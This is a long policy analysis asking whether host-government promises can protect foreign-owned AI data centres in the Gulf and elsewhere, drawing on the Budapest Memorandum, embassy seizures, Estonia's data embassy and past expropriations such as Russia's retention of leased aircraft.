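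The administration argues in the rule that the UAE has earned this trust. The country has been a Major Defense Partner of the United States since 2024, helped in the war with Iran and has invested more than $1 trillion in the American economy. It also enforces controls on sensitive goods, and an American export control officer is stationed there. Supporters think these ties make a break unlikely. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington research group, told EnterpriseAM that there was "a genuine lock-in effect" between the big American cloud companies and the Gulf.

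Critics reply that Washington gave up its conditions and got little in return. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on China. It warned that limits on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres in the UAE had ended along with the licences, and that the US government now had less information and legal authority to protect model weights there. Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted the commerce secretary to testify about the risks, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Democrats have also asked whether an Abu Dhabi firm's $500 million purchase of 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture influenced the chip approvals.

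The complaint about Chinese access is now partly out of date. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that they know gives Chinese companies a significant amount of computing (the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips), as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. But the new rule does not restore the security conditions in G42's licence, so the critics' complaint about those still applies.

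### What makes a promise believable

Economists and political scientists call a commitment credible if the promiser will still have reason to keep it when the time comes. Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a company benefits from letting others sue it, because otherwise nobody would lend it money or sign a contract with it. Governments find it harder to bind themselves this way because they can change their own laws.

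In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), Douglass North and Barry Weingast gave a well-known example of a government making its promises credible. They argued that the English crown could borrow far more after 1688 because Parliament could now stop it from cheating its lenders. Government debt rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years, though historians dispute how much of the rise was due to Parliament.

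For a promise about an AI cluster, the basic condition is:

> gain from breaking the promise < chance of being caught × cost of being caught

Suppose secretly copying a model's weights would be worth $5 billion to a host government, and getting caught would cost it $20 billion in sanctions and lost chips. Its promise not to copy them is credible only if it thinks the chance of getting caught is above 25%. If it puts the chance at 10%, the cost would have to exceed $50 billion. A government that sends police into a data centre is certain to be found out, so an assurance should work better against open seizure than against copying.

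The parties can also give the host more to lose by breaking its promises. They might put money in an account abroad that the host forfeits if it does so, deliver chips in instalments, or sign a treaty that lets the owner take the host to arbitration.

### The Budapest Memorandum

Ukraine's experience is the usual warning against relying on assurances. When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian territory, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Russia, the United States and Britain signed a memorandum with Ukraine in Budapest on 5 December 1994, as it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The three powers promised to respect Ukraine's borders, not to use force or economic coercion against it, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments. They also promised to seek help for Ukraine from the UN Security Council if it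 faced aggression involving nuclear weapons. The last warheads left for Russia in 1996.

The memorandum is public and its main promises are clear, but it provided for no inspectors, court or penalties. American negotiators insisted on the English word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to defend Ukraine with troops. When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Ukraine asked for the promised consultations and Russia refused to take part. Ukraine asked again in February 2022, days before Russia's full-scale invasion.

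The memorandum illustrates four ways in which an assurance can fail.

A state that gives an assurance may go back on it once it has what it wanted. Russia had a reason to keep its word while Ukraine still held the warheads, but after 1996 Ukraine had nothing left to withhold. A cluster's owner likewise loses leverage once its chips arrive in the host country, so it has good reason to deliver them in stages.

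A new government may not feel bound by its predecessor's promise. Boris Yeltsin signed the Budapest Memorandum for Russia in 1994, promising to respect Ukraine's borders. Twenty years later, Vladimir Putin suggested that the revolution in Kyiv had produced a new state, to which Russia had promised nothing. Under international law, a state's obligations survive a change of government, but Russia annexed Crimea anyway.

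American policy on AI chips can also change when the administration does. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. The July 2026 rule took effect without the public notice and comment period that most regulations need, and a later administration could probably reverse it just as quickly.

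Sometimes a state lacks the power to keep its promise. Britain and the United States could take Ukraine's case to the Security Council, but Russia has a veto there. The UAE can promise that its own police will stay out of a data centre, but not that Iran won't fire at it. The UAE's friendship with Washington did not prevent the strikes of March 2026 and may have made the country a more likely target. Against a third state, a host can credibly offer only its own effort, such as air defence for the site, quick permits for repairs and safe passage for engineers.

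The last kind of failure is a breach that nobody can detect in time, or that nobody is willing to punish. The soldiers who seized Crimea wore no national insignia, and Putin denied that they were Russian until after the annexation. A government that copied model weights could deny it for much longer. Punishment is also uncertain when the victim's allies have other interests. The United States imposed sanctions on Russia and armed Ukraine, but it would not fight a nuclear power. It might also hesitate to punish the UAE over one company's data centre, because it has military bases in the country and the UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States.

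The memorandum gave Ukraine a strong argument when it asked for weapons and sanctions. An owner might likewise use a host's written promise to persuade its home government to act, but such a promise is a poor substitute for an asset the owner can still withhold.

### A court's test for assurances

In *Othman v United Kingdom* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights considered whether Britain could deport the cleric Omar Othman, better known as Abu Qatada, to Jordan, which had promised not to mistreat him. The court listed 11 factors for judging such assurances. A few concern only torture or membership of the European human rights convention, but most of the others could also apply to assurances about an AI cluster.

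| What the court asks | What it means for a cluster |
|---|---|
| Has the court seen the terms? | Outsiders cannot read the Microsoft–G42 agreement or the November 2025 licence conditions, so other investors cannot judge them |
| Are the terms specific? | The host should name the acts it rules out, such as entering the data halls, cutting the power or demanding weights |
| Can the person who gave the promise bind the state? | G42's signature does not bind the UAE, and a trade minister may not be able to bind the security services |
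| Will local authorities comply? | The electricity company, the visa office and the licensing authority can each stop the site from working |
| Is the forbidden conduct legal in that country? | If the law allows emergency requisition, the host may need to change the law as well as make a promise |
| How strong are relations, and has the state kept similar promises? | The Gulf states have long ties with Washington but only a short record with large AI clusters |
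| Can anyone verify compliance? | An owner can see a power cut at once, but may never find out that someone has copied the weights |
| Have courts examined the promise? | No court is publicly known to have tested any of these AI agreements |

Jordan's promise about Othman's own treatment was detailed and allowed a Jordanian human rights group to visit him in prison, and the court accepted it. The court still blocked the deportation, because a Jordanian court might have convicted him on evidence obtained by torturing other people, and the assurances did not adequately address that risk. Britain and Jordan then signed a treaty that added fair-trial protections. Othman returned in 2013, and Jordanian courts acquitted him the following year.

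One lesson from the case is that an assurance has to cover each act that would stop the site from working, because a host could keep a promise not to seize a cluster and still refuse visas to its engineers. The court also examined Jordan's promise while Othman was still in Britain. In the same way, an owner should test an assurance before the chips leave home, while it can still refuse to send them.

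### The host's fear that supplies will stop

Host governments have their own reasons to distrust promises. Under the arrangement of May 2025, G42's reported share was 100,000 chips a year. Six months later it got a licence for 35,000, and its first batch reached the UAE about a year after the original announcement. The UAE Embassy's *Pax Silica and UAE-US Partnerships* (2026) says that such trust grows "transaction by transaction", a phrase that suggests patience and may also reflect the UAE's experience with the chip deal.

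Saudi Arabia's position is less secure than the UAE's. Park told EnterpriseAM that the UAE now has a standing legal status, whereas the Saudi company Humain depends on a licence that Washington can revoke for a particular product or user. For G42, however, the UAE's status is temporary, and Washington can end it early by giving notice.

The American rule of November 2026 adds to the host's worries because it can affect chips already in place. If a foreign data centre begins providing Chinese companies with computing above the threshold, its operator may need American permission to continue, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that were already doing so got 90 days to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. BIS had previously advised that its rules did not cover renting out computing power, according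 to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An operator in Malaysia could therefore have bought chips and signed customers in line with official guidance that later changed.

Malaysia is also one of five countries for which the rule added a licence requirement on new chips, along with Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes an exception for certain parties with American ties. This gives hosts a reason to prefer American tenants, whose chip supplies Washington is less likely to stop.

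A supplier can also cut off software or cloud services. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Microsoft restored them within days, after Nayara went to court in Delhi. Earlier that year, Microsoft had promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud services in Europe. That is probably as much as a company can honestly promise, because it would have to obey the order if it lost in court.

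The UAE has tried to protect itself by ensuring that Americans would also lose money if the relationship broke down. It has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and G42's shareholders include Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake. If G42 became an American company, its chip supply would be safer, but US law enforcement could use a warrant to obtain its data anywhere in the world. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that this would "fatally compromise" G42's offer to governments that want AI services beyond the reach of American law.

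Delivering chips in small, regular batches protects the owner because Washington can stop the deliveries, but this also worries the host. A host that expects to lose its supply has less to gain from keeping its promises and more reason to look for Chinese chips. Washington could reduce this risk by publishing a list of the breaches that would halt deliveries and giving the host time to correct them. The host would then know what it had to do to keep receiving chips, though Washington would lose some freedom to use them as leverage in unrelated disputes.

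## What do seized embassies show, and would embassy status protect a data centre?

The recent AI assurances have almost no track record, but governments have promised for centuries not to enter each other's embassies, and they usually keep that promise. Like a foreign-owned cluster, an embassy depends on the host state for electricity, water and police protection. Some governments now want to offer foreign data centres a similar legal status.

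### The rule and why states follow it

The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, a 1961 treaty that almost every state has joined, makes embassies inviolable. Under Article 22, the host state's agents may not enter an embassy without the consent of the head of the mission. The building and its contents are exempt from search, requisition and seizure by a court. The host must also take all appropriate steps to protect the site from intrusion and damage, so it can breach the treaty by failing to keep out a crowd as well as by sending in the police.

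Article 45 applies after two countries break off relations or one recalls its diplomats. The host must still respect and protect the embassy, its property and its archives, even if the two countries are at war. The absent state can ask a third country to look after the building.

No police force enforces the convention. Denza's *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (2009), an introduction written for the United Nations, attributes the convention's success partly to reciprocity. Every state both sends and receives diplomats, so a government that mistreats foreign diplomats puts its own at risk.

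### Tehran, 1979

The best-known failure of embassy protection happened in Tehran in 1979. On 14 February, days after Iran's revolution, armed men overran the US embassy, and the new authorities got them out within hours. On 4 November, several hundred students broke in, angry that the United States had admitted the deposed Shah for medical treatment. The embassy repeatedly asked for help, but this time the security forces did not intervene. The students took dozens of Americans hostage, and 52 remained captive until the crisis ended.

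The revolution's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, soon endorsed the occupation. On 17 November he declared that it would continue until the United States handed over the Shah and his property. By then President Carter had frozen Iranian government assets under American control, worth about $12 billion.

The United States also sued Iran at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which settles disputes between states. In May 1980 the court found that the students had not been acting for the state when they broke in, but that Iran had failed in its duty to protect the embassy. It held that the occupation became the state's own act once Iran's leaders endorsed it. The court ordered Iran to free the hostages, give up the building and pay reparations. Iran took no part in the case and did not comply.

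A host government could treat a crowd occupying a data centre the same way. Even if it had neither planned nor wanted the intrusion, it could wait a few days to see whether the occupation was popular or useful, then decide whether to clear the building or adopt the occupiers' demands.

An American rescue attempt failed in April 1980, and eight servicemen died. In September Iraq invaded Iran, which made the frozen money more valuable to Tehran. Algeria then mediated the Algiers Accords of 19 January 1981. The United States agreed to release most of the frozen assets, and both sides accepted a tribunal in The Hague to decide financial claims.

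Neither government trusted the other enough to act first, so they used an escrow account, in which a neutral party holds money until both sides have done what they promised. The United States moved about $8 billion into the account, and Algeria authorised payment once the hostages had left Iran on 20 January, after 444 days in captivity. Iran received a little under $3 billion immediately. Most of the rest went to repay bank loans or stayed in escrow to cover the banks' claims.

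Denza credits the judgment with helping the United States to keep international support and secure the hostages' release. That seems plausible, but they were released eight months after the judgment, on the same day the money was transferred. The freeze on Iran's assets probably did more to change its position. If so, the case offers some hope for data-centre clusters in the Gulf, whose governments hold far more wealth abroad than Iran did.

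Iran never returned the building, part of which is now a museum. If the equipment at the imagined 1 GW site loses $8 billion in value a year, even a seizure that ended after 444 days would cost the owner about $9.7 billion.

The embassy also lost its secrets. Staff shredded documents as the students broke in, but some shredders only cut paper into long strips. Iranians spent years piecing the strips together and published the results in dozens of volumes. A cluster's owner could make a similar mistake by encrypting the model weights but leaving the keys in the building, or by starting to erase the weights too late.

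### Quito, Tehran again and Kabul

In April 2024, Ecuadorian police openly forced their way into Mexico's embassy in Quito to arrest Jorge Glas, a former vice-president with corruption convictions, hours after Mexico had granted him asylum. Mexico broke off relations and sued Ecuador at the ICJ, and governments across Latin America condemned the raid, but Ecuador kept Glas in custody.

Mexico asked the court for an urgent order to protect the embassy while the case continued. The court refused in May 2024, partly because Ecuador had formally assured the court that it would protect the premises, though it gave this assurance only after it had the man it wanted in custody.

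In January 2016, after Saudi Arabia executed the Shia cleric Nimr al-Nimr, protesters ransacked and burned parts of the Saudi embassy in Tehran and attacked the Saudi consulate in Mashhad. Unlike in 1979, Iran's government did not side with the crowd. President Rouhani condemned the attacks and the police made dozens of arrests, but the government had still failed to protect the buildings. Saudi Arabia broke off relations, and the two countries did not agree to restore them until March 2023.

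The United States lost the use of its embassy in Kabul without anyone storming it. Staff had been destroying sensitive material for several days before helicopters carried them to the airport on 15 August 2021, as the Taliban entered the city. American diplomats soon resumed their work on Afghanistan from Qatar.

An AI company could move its engineers and its data that way, but not its chips. The half a million chips at the imagined 1 GW site would fill about 6,900 racks, at 72 chips to a rack. Each rack weighs roughly 1.4 tonnes, so together they would weigh more than 9,000 tonnes. By weight alone, moving them would take over 120 flights by a C-17, the large military transport plane that flew many people out of Kabul.

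### How typical are these cases?

Famous cases make embassies seem less safe than they are. China and the United States each have more than 270 embassies, consulates and other missions abroad, and in most years no host government is publicly known to have sent police into any of them by force. If, as a rough guess, the world has 10,000 diplomatic missions and host states break into one a year, the average mission would be broken into once every 10,000 years.

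But the risk is concentrated in a few places. Crowds in Tehran overran the American embassy twice in 1979, the British one in 2011 and the Saudi one in 2016. The worldwide average is therefore of little help to an owner, who learns more from how the host country behaved the last time it quarrelled with the owner's government.

Embassies' good record may also not carry over to clusters. A host gains little from seizing an embassy unless it wants the people or papers inside, whereas a large cluster holds tens of billions of dollars of equipment and perhaps a model the host could not build itself.

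Reciprocity is also weaker for data centres than for embassies. The UAE has diplomats in Washington whom it wants to protect, but it doesn't have as many AI clusters in the United States as American companies have in the UAE. The arrangement of May 2025 might partly correct this, because the UAE committed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. Washington could freeze these US data centres if Abu Dhabi seized an American company's cluster.

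### Estonia's data embassy

A data embassy is a set of servers that one state keeps in another under embassy-like protection. Estonia, which runs most of its public services online, made the first agreement to set one up, with Luxembourg, in June 2017. The site is a room of servers holding copies of the data Estonia would need if it lost the servers at home.

An Estonian official told Desmarais in 2019 that the room was "our territory, our jurisdiction". Luxembourg's government described it more cautiously in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), the bill to approve the agreement. The site is not legally an embassy, and the Vienna Convention does not apply to it. Its protection comes entirely from the agreement. The first article defines the terms, and the other nine would matter to a cluster in different ways.

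| Article | What it says | What it would mean for a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Luxembourg supplies the space in full working condition, and Estonia pays rent | The host is still the landlord |
| 3 | The premises are exempt from search, requisition and seizure by a court. Officials need Estonia's approval to enter, but can presume it in a fire or other dangerous emergency | A host could invent or exaggerate an emergency |
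| 4 | Luxembourg must protect the site as well as it protects its own | A weak host would owe only weak protection |
| 5 | Estonia's equipment and licences are immune from every form of legal process | The clause covers a state's property, so a company's chips would need different wording |
| 6 | The data count as Estonian archives, which nobody may search or seize. Estonia may encrypt its communications, and in an outage the site gets the same priority as embassies | Similar wording could cover model weights |
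| 7 | Estonia may not use the site in ways incompatible with the agreement's purpose | The host might object to a new kind of AI work |
| 8 | Three arbitrators settle disputes, and the ICJ's president can appoint any that are missing | The host could not block a case by refusing to choose an arbitrator |
| 9 | Amendments need both governments' written agreement | The host could not rewrite the terms alone |
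| 10 | Either government can end the agreement with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg must then hand the data and equipment only to Estonia's representative | The owner would have time to leave |

The agreement is weaker than the Vienna Convention in at least two ways. Denza notes that officials may not enter an embassy without consent even in an emergency, whereas Article 3 of the agreement lets Luxembourg presume consent in one. The agreement also gives people no immunity, so Luxembourg could arrest a technician who had the password even though it could not search the servers.

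Under Article 10, if nobody can identify Estonia's authorised representative, Luxembourg must protect the data and equipment as it would its own archives until a legal representative appears. The clause would be useful if a foreign army occupied Estonia.

No serious dispute about the site is publicly known, but Estonia and Luxembourg are allies in NATO and the European Union, and Luxembourg has little use for Estonian land records. Estonia also kept its original data and sent copies to a safer country. An American company that builds its main training cluster in the Gulf is putting its primary facility, rather than a backup, in a more exposed country.

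Monaco opened its own site in Luxembourg in July 2021, according to Luxembourg.public.lu's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. It similarly keeps sensitive data in a friendly country under guarantees of immunity. Monaco covers only about two square kilometres, so one disaster could easily destroy every copy kept at home, as happened to some AWS customers in Bahrain.

### The Saudi and Emirati proposals

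Saudi Arabia has proposed something broader. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law and asked for comments over the following month, as Singh reported in *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law*. The draft describes three kinds of data centre, or "hub":

- A Private Hub is for a foreign government's own use, under an agreement between the two governments.
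- An Extended Hub belongs to a foreign operator, which hosts data and services under foreign law. This also needs an agreement between governments, and the foreign government must guarantee that the operator follows the relevant laws and good practice, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm.
- A Virtual Hub belongs to an approved service provider, which applies the law of a designated foreign state to its customers' content.

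Legal protection would depend on the type of hub. *Shaping the future of data sovereignty*, an analysis by another law firm, CMS, finds that Private Hubs would have immunities like those of diplomatic missions and that Virtual Hubs would have none. It finds that the position of Extended Hubs, the category closest to an American company's cluster, is unclear.

The draft would also let the Saudi government override or end a hub's protection. Singh notes that the government could intervene directly in a hub in an emergency. The Council of Ministers could end any arrangement on national security grounds, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*. Al Tamimi & Company (2025), a regional law firm, lists diplomatic problems as another possible reason. After an arrangement ended, Private and Extended Hubs would keep their privileges for whatever period the two governments had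 agreed, while a Virtual Hub might keep them for only 120 days. The government could therefore withdraw the protection during a diplomatic crisis, when an owner would be most likely to need it.

None of this seems to be law yet. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* described the text in 2026 as a draft not in force. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy*, published in July 2026, does not list it among the new AI and data rules.

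The Emirati proposal comes from a company, G42, which launched a "Digital Embassies" framework in January 2026 for governments that want to run AI abroad while keeping legal authority over their data and systems. The National (2026) reported that agreements between governments would settle in advance who has jurisdiction, and quoted a supportive Emirati assistant foreign minister. Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026) describes the framework as part of a sales effort for G42's data centres.

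India and the UAE agreed that month to consider setting up digital embassies, according to *India, UAE to Explore 'Digital Embassies' for Sovereign Data Security* (2026), but no publicly known Emirati treaty grants this status to a foreign AI site.

In May 2026 the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain published a model framework for digital embassies, *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026). ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* (2026) describes earlier arrangements as ad hoc experiments between pairs of countries. A shared template could make later treaties quicker to write, but it doesn't oblige any government to sign one.

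### Could the status cover a private cluster?

Two governments could protect a company's cluster by treaty. Denza notes that agreements on foreign troops and international organisations already borrow from the Vienna Convention, and international law does not reserve this kind of protection for diplomats. The United States would find it much harder to simply declare a cluster part of its embassy. The convention protects buildings used for a mission's work, such as representing the home state and negotiating with the host, and an embassy needs the host's consent to open offices in another town.

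The host would have reason to hesitate. At the 1961 conference that produced the convention, many governments worried about radio transmitters in embassies they could not enter. The compromise required the host's consent to a transmitter but dropped wording that might have implied a right to inspect it. A 1 GW cluster would raise the same worry on a larger scale, since the host would be supplying a city's worth of electricity to a building that its police and safety inspectors could not enter.

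The home state would also take on new duties. Under the Saudi draft it would have to vouch for the operator of an Extended Hub, so the US government could have to answer for a private company's conduct. The company's lenders might object too, because if the chips were immune from every form of legal process, a bank might be unable to repossess them when the company stopped paying its debts.

### What it would add against each threat

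Against the host government, the main benefit would be clarity, since a police search or an emergency requisition would plainly break the treaty even if it were legal under local law. Any dispute would also be between two governments, which could take it to arbitration. Like any other assurance, the treaty would need to cover electricity, water, repairs and visas as well as entry to the building.

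Embassy status would give less protection against spying. In the 1980s the United States found that Soviet builders had hidden listening devices in the structure of its new embassy in Moscow. It stopped construction in 1985, eventually rebuilt the top floors with American workers and did not open the building until 2000. A company that rents data halls from a state-backed developer such as G42 should have similar concerns about who built them, even if the treaty restricts entry.

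A successor government would inherit the treaty, but Iran's revolutionaries had inherited the Vienna Convention and still endorsed the occupation of the American embassy. A new government that wants foreign recognition and the use of its own embassies has more reason to comply. It could also end the treaty lawfully by giving notice. Estonia's agreement requires 24 months, which is one to two thirds of a chip's three-to-six-year working life and long enough to move the work elsewhere or wear out many of the chips. The 120 days that the Saudi draft gives Virtual Hubs would be too short to build a replacement site, since even the fastest large American sites take about a year.

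Such a treaty would not cover a missile strike by a third state, and even real embassies are not safe from one. On 1 April 2024 an air strike widely attributed to Israel destroyed an Iranian consular building in Damascus and killed several senior IRGC officers. Two weeks later Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel. The building's official status had given Iran a stronger reason to retaliate. If a cluster in the Gulf had a similar tie to the US government, an attacker might fear a stronger American response. But Iran, which has already named American companies' sites as targets, might also have more reason to attack the cluster.

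## What do past seizures of foreign property show?

Besides embassies, AI clusters are usually compared to expropriated property, because governments have made a lot of money by seizing foreign-owned oil fields, mines and factories, whereas a host state has little use for an embassy building.

### How often governments take foreign property

The political scientist Stephen Kobrin compiled the best-known count of expropriations in developing countries. He included forced sales and forced contract changes as well as formal nationalisations. If a government took several firms in one industry in the same year, he counted that as one act. Between 1960 and 1976 he found 511 acts in 76 countries, affecting 1,535 firms, or only about 5% of the foreign-owned firms there.

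The annual count of expropriation acts peaked at 83 in 1975 and fell below 20 by the end of the decade. By then many governments had already taken the oil fields and mines they most wanted, and had learned to get money from foreign firms through taxes and regulation instead. Minor (1994), in *The Demise of Expropriation as an Instrument of LDC Policy 1980-1992*, found that the decline had continued and thought expropriation was unlikely to return soon. Expropriations began to rise again in the mid-1990s, though not to the level of the 1970s. Up to 2006, when the main counts end, mining and oil companies were the most exposed, and governments tended to act when mineral prices were high.

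These counts can't give the yearly risk of seizure for a data centre, because they leave out rich countries and a small factory can count for as much as an oil industry. The US government's audit office, the GAO, concluded in *Nationalizations and Expropriations of U.S. Direct Private Foreign Investment* that it was virtually impossible to get complete figures for the value of what American investors had lost.

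Past seizures are more useful for testing ideas about why governments take property. In *Reassessing the link between political stability and expropriation propensity*, Minor repeated an earlier study and doubted that political instability was linked to expropriation. He suggested looking at economic performance instead. However, hard times do not always make governments more likely to seize property. Data for 1971 to 2006 show fewer expropriations during financial crises, perhaps because a government that needs loans can't risk frightening lenders.

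Advanced technology may not protect a company either. *Expropriation of foreign direct investments* tested whether governments chose their targets based on the value of each firm's technology to the country. The data did not support this, and fitted better with governments acting in their own political interest. A cluster's owner should therefore be wary of assuming that harm to the economy would deter the host government from seizing it.

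A local partner might reduce the risk of seizure. Of the oil subsidiaries that governments seized, 94% were more than 85% foreign-owned, compared with 60% of the firms seized across all industries. But the figures don't cover firms that governments left alone, so they may only show that oil companies rarely had local partners.

### Oil in Mexico and Iran

On 18 March 1938, President Lázaro Cárdenas took over most of Mexico's foreign-owned oil industry after the companies refused to comply with a wage award that the Supreme Court had upheld on 1 March. The companies responded with a boycott, refusing to ship Mexican oil and pressing suppliers to withhold equipment. Mexican workers kept the fields running, and Mexico found buyers in Germany and Italy. Output fell by less than a fifth in 1938 and had mostly recovered by the following year.

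The Second World War gave Washington a reason to settle. In 1942, the American companies still in dispute were awarded about $24 million plus interest, a small fraction of what they had claimed. The largest company, controlled by Royal Dutch Shell, did not settle until 1947.

Iran fared much worse. In March 1951 its parliament nationalised the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, now BP, which ran the world's largest refinery, at Abadan. The last British staff left in early October. Iran's oil output fell from about 241 million barrels in 1950 to under 11 million in 1952.

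Iranian staff kept part of the refinery running without foreign engineers, supplying the home market. Selling the oil abroad was the bigger problem, because the large oil companies refused to buy it and Britain pursued those who tried to. After the United States and Britain helped to overthrow the prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, in 1953, a consortium of foreign companies took over operations, while Iran kept legal ownership of the oil. Anglo-Iranian received 40% of the consortium, as well as payments from Iran and the other members.

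A boycott like that would do less harm to a government that had seized a cluster, since it could use the computing itself and wouldn't need tankers or foreign customers. An embargo on parts and new chips would hurt it more.

### Venezuela's unpaid awards

In February 2007, after oil prices had more than doubled in five years, President Hugo Chávez ordered foreign companies to give Venezuela's state oil company, PDVSA, at least 60% of each heavy-oil project in the Orinoco Belt. The timing fits Vernon's obsolescing bargain, since the companies had already built the plants.

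PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company, took over operations on 1 May. The company kept some access to foreign expertise because Chevron, Total, BP and Statoil stayed on as minority partners. ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips refused the terms, left and went to arbitration.

ConocoPhillips won about $2 billion from PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company, in 2018 and $8.7 billion from Venezuela itself in 2019. By early 2026 it had collected less than $1 billion and said it was still owed about $12 billion, including interest. ExxonMobil won $1.6 billion in 2014, but a review panel annulled most of that award in 2017. Creditors have spent years pursuing Citgo, PDVSA's American refining company, and in November 2025 a US judge approved a sale of Citgo's parent company to pay some of them.

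Chips seized in 2007 would have been worthless long before the first of these awards.

### How Russia kept hundreds of foreign aircraft

Like an AI cluster, an airliner is an expensive machine that depends on foreign parts, software and specialist maintenance, which makes it a closer match than an oil field. Russian airlines rented most of their Western aircraft from foreign leasing companies, and in 2022 Russia stopped the airlines from returning them.

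*Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (Butcher, 2025), the London judgment on the resulting insurance claims, sets out the events day by day. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On 25 February, the European Union banned the supply of aircraft to Russia and gave leasing companies until 28 March to end their existing contracts. On 26 February, AerCap, the largest leasing company, asked Russian airlines to fly its aircraft to France, Spain or Ireland.

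On 4 March, Russian officials began telling airlines to register foreign aircraft in Russia. The next day, they advised the airlines to stop flying these aircraft abroad because the owners might have them impounded. An export ban took effect on 10 March, 14 days after the invasion.

Whether an owner got an aircraft back depended largely on where it was in those two weeks. On 8 March, a Dubai Aerospace Enterprise aircraft flew to Mexico City, where the company repossessed it. Another flew to Hong Kong the same day but returned to Russia. Russia's transport minister, Vitaly Savelyev, said the country lost 78 aircraft in all, but later put the figure at 75.

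Russian airlines had little say in whether they could return planes. A shareholder in S7, Russia's largest private airline, said it took eight months to get permission to return two Boeing 737 MAX jets, even though Russia had banned that model from flying.

Savelyev told senators in March 2022 that "we took someone else's property". By June he said that Russia had expropriated nothing. He said the airlines were still paying rent in roubles into restricted accounts, and that sanctions stopped them from paying in foreign currency. A host government that took over a cluster could similarly insist that its foreign owner still owned the chips.

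UA.News' *Russia has extended the right of airlines not to return Boeing* cites Russian media figures showing that airlines had 515 leased Western-built aircraft in February 2022, and that 407 of them are still in Russia. Savelyev said owners had wanted to take back 595, so the two figures may cover different sets of aircraft.

### How the aircraft went on flying

In September 2022, President Putin asked how long the aircraft would last: "one year, two, three?" Most of the fleet has lasted more than three years.

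A year into the war in Ukraine, Russian airlines were operating 467 Airbus and Boeing jets, down from 544 before it (Philip, 2023, *Russian airlines continue operating Western-made fleet by moving components from old aircrafts*). They repaired some aircraft with parts taken from others and imported the rest of the parts through other countries. At least $1.2 billion worth of parts reached them between May 2022 and June 2023, according to a Reuters analysis carried in Cyprus Mail's *How Russia keeps its fleet of Western jets in the air* (2023).

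The manufacturers had stopped supplying Russia, but they could not control what their customers did with the parts. Twelve shipments that Airbus's subsidiary Satair sent to an Indian company later went to Russian buyers, according to Investigate Europe's *Boeing and Airbus shipments passed on to Russia via India, despite sanctions*. The Finnish broadcaster YLE counted about 4,000 shipments of Boeing or Airbus parts to Russia by September 2024. Almost a third came from the UAE, according to Euromaidan Press' *YLE* (2025). This record is awkward for the UAE, which is now asking Washington to trust it with AI chips, although private traders rather than the government sent the parts.

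The shortages are now more visible. In June 2026, the newspaper Kommersant reported that 130 of the 673 aircraft at Russia's 11 largest airlines, or 19%, were out of use. Topky's *Ruské nebo zíva prázdnotou* breaks down the figures by airline and shows that the newest models were worst affected. S7 had grounded 32 Airbus A320neos because of engine problems, and Ural Airlines had grounded all eight of its A321neos. Some experts still considered the overall result quite good after years of sanctions.

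Russia has asked Vietnam to lend it aircraft with their crews as the Western fleet it seized deteriorates, according to Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026). Ethiopia had already turned down a similar request because it feared American sanctions. About 10% of aircraft would normally be idle in summer, according to the same article.

### What the aircraft's owners recovered

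Russia eventually paid for about half of the aircraft it kept. Vedomosti's *Авиакомпании в 2025 году завершили страховое урегулирование по 50 самолетам* (2026) reported settlements covering 145 aircraft in 2023, nine in 2024 and 50 in 2025. AerCap received about $1.3 billion from its settlements in 2023. Because of sanctions, it needed US government permission to accept at least some of the money, according to its lawyers in Cravath's *Four Decades for Justice*.

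Russia probably paid partly because an aircraft with disputed ownership is hard to use abroad, where a court could impound it. The government also wanted to keep its airlines in business, and had set aside about 300 billion roubles to buy aircraft.

Owners also claimed on their own insurance. In June 2025, Butcher ruled that they had lost the aircraft on 10 March 2022, when the export ban took effect. He treated the ban as a "restraint" or "detention" by a government, which their war-risk insurance covered. AerCap won just over $1 billion, about half what it had sought under a broader part of its policy, as Claims Journal's *War Risks Insurers Win Bid to Appeal UK Ruling on Jets Lost* (2026) reported.

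On 31 March 2026 the Court of Appeal gave three insurers permission to appeal against the ruling, including on whether the owners had suffered a total loss, according to 7KBW's *War risks insurers permission to appeal in AerCap Ireland Ltd v AIG* (2026). No judgment on the appeal is publicly known. In May, two of the insurers failed to recover about $340 million from other insurers.

AerCap had recovered $3 billion by the middle of 2026, according to The Currency's *From Russia with love* (2026). That is more than the $2.7 billion net charge that AerCap (2025) said it took in 2022, and about 85% of the nearly $3.5 billion at which its insurance policy valued the lost aircraft. The money doesn't fully compensate AerCap for four years of delay and lost rent, but the company has done far better than ConocoPhillips has in Venezuela.

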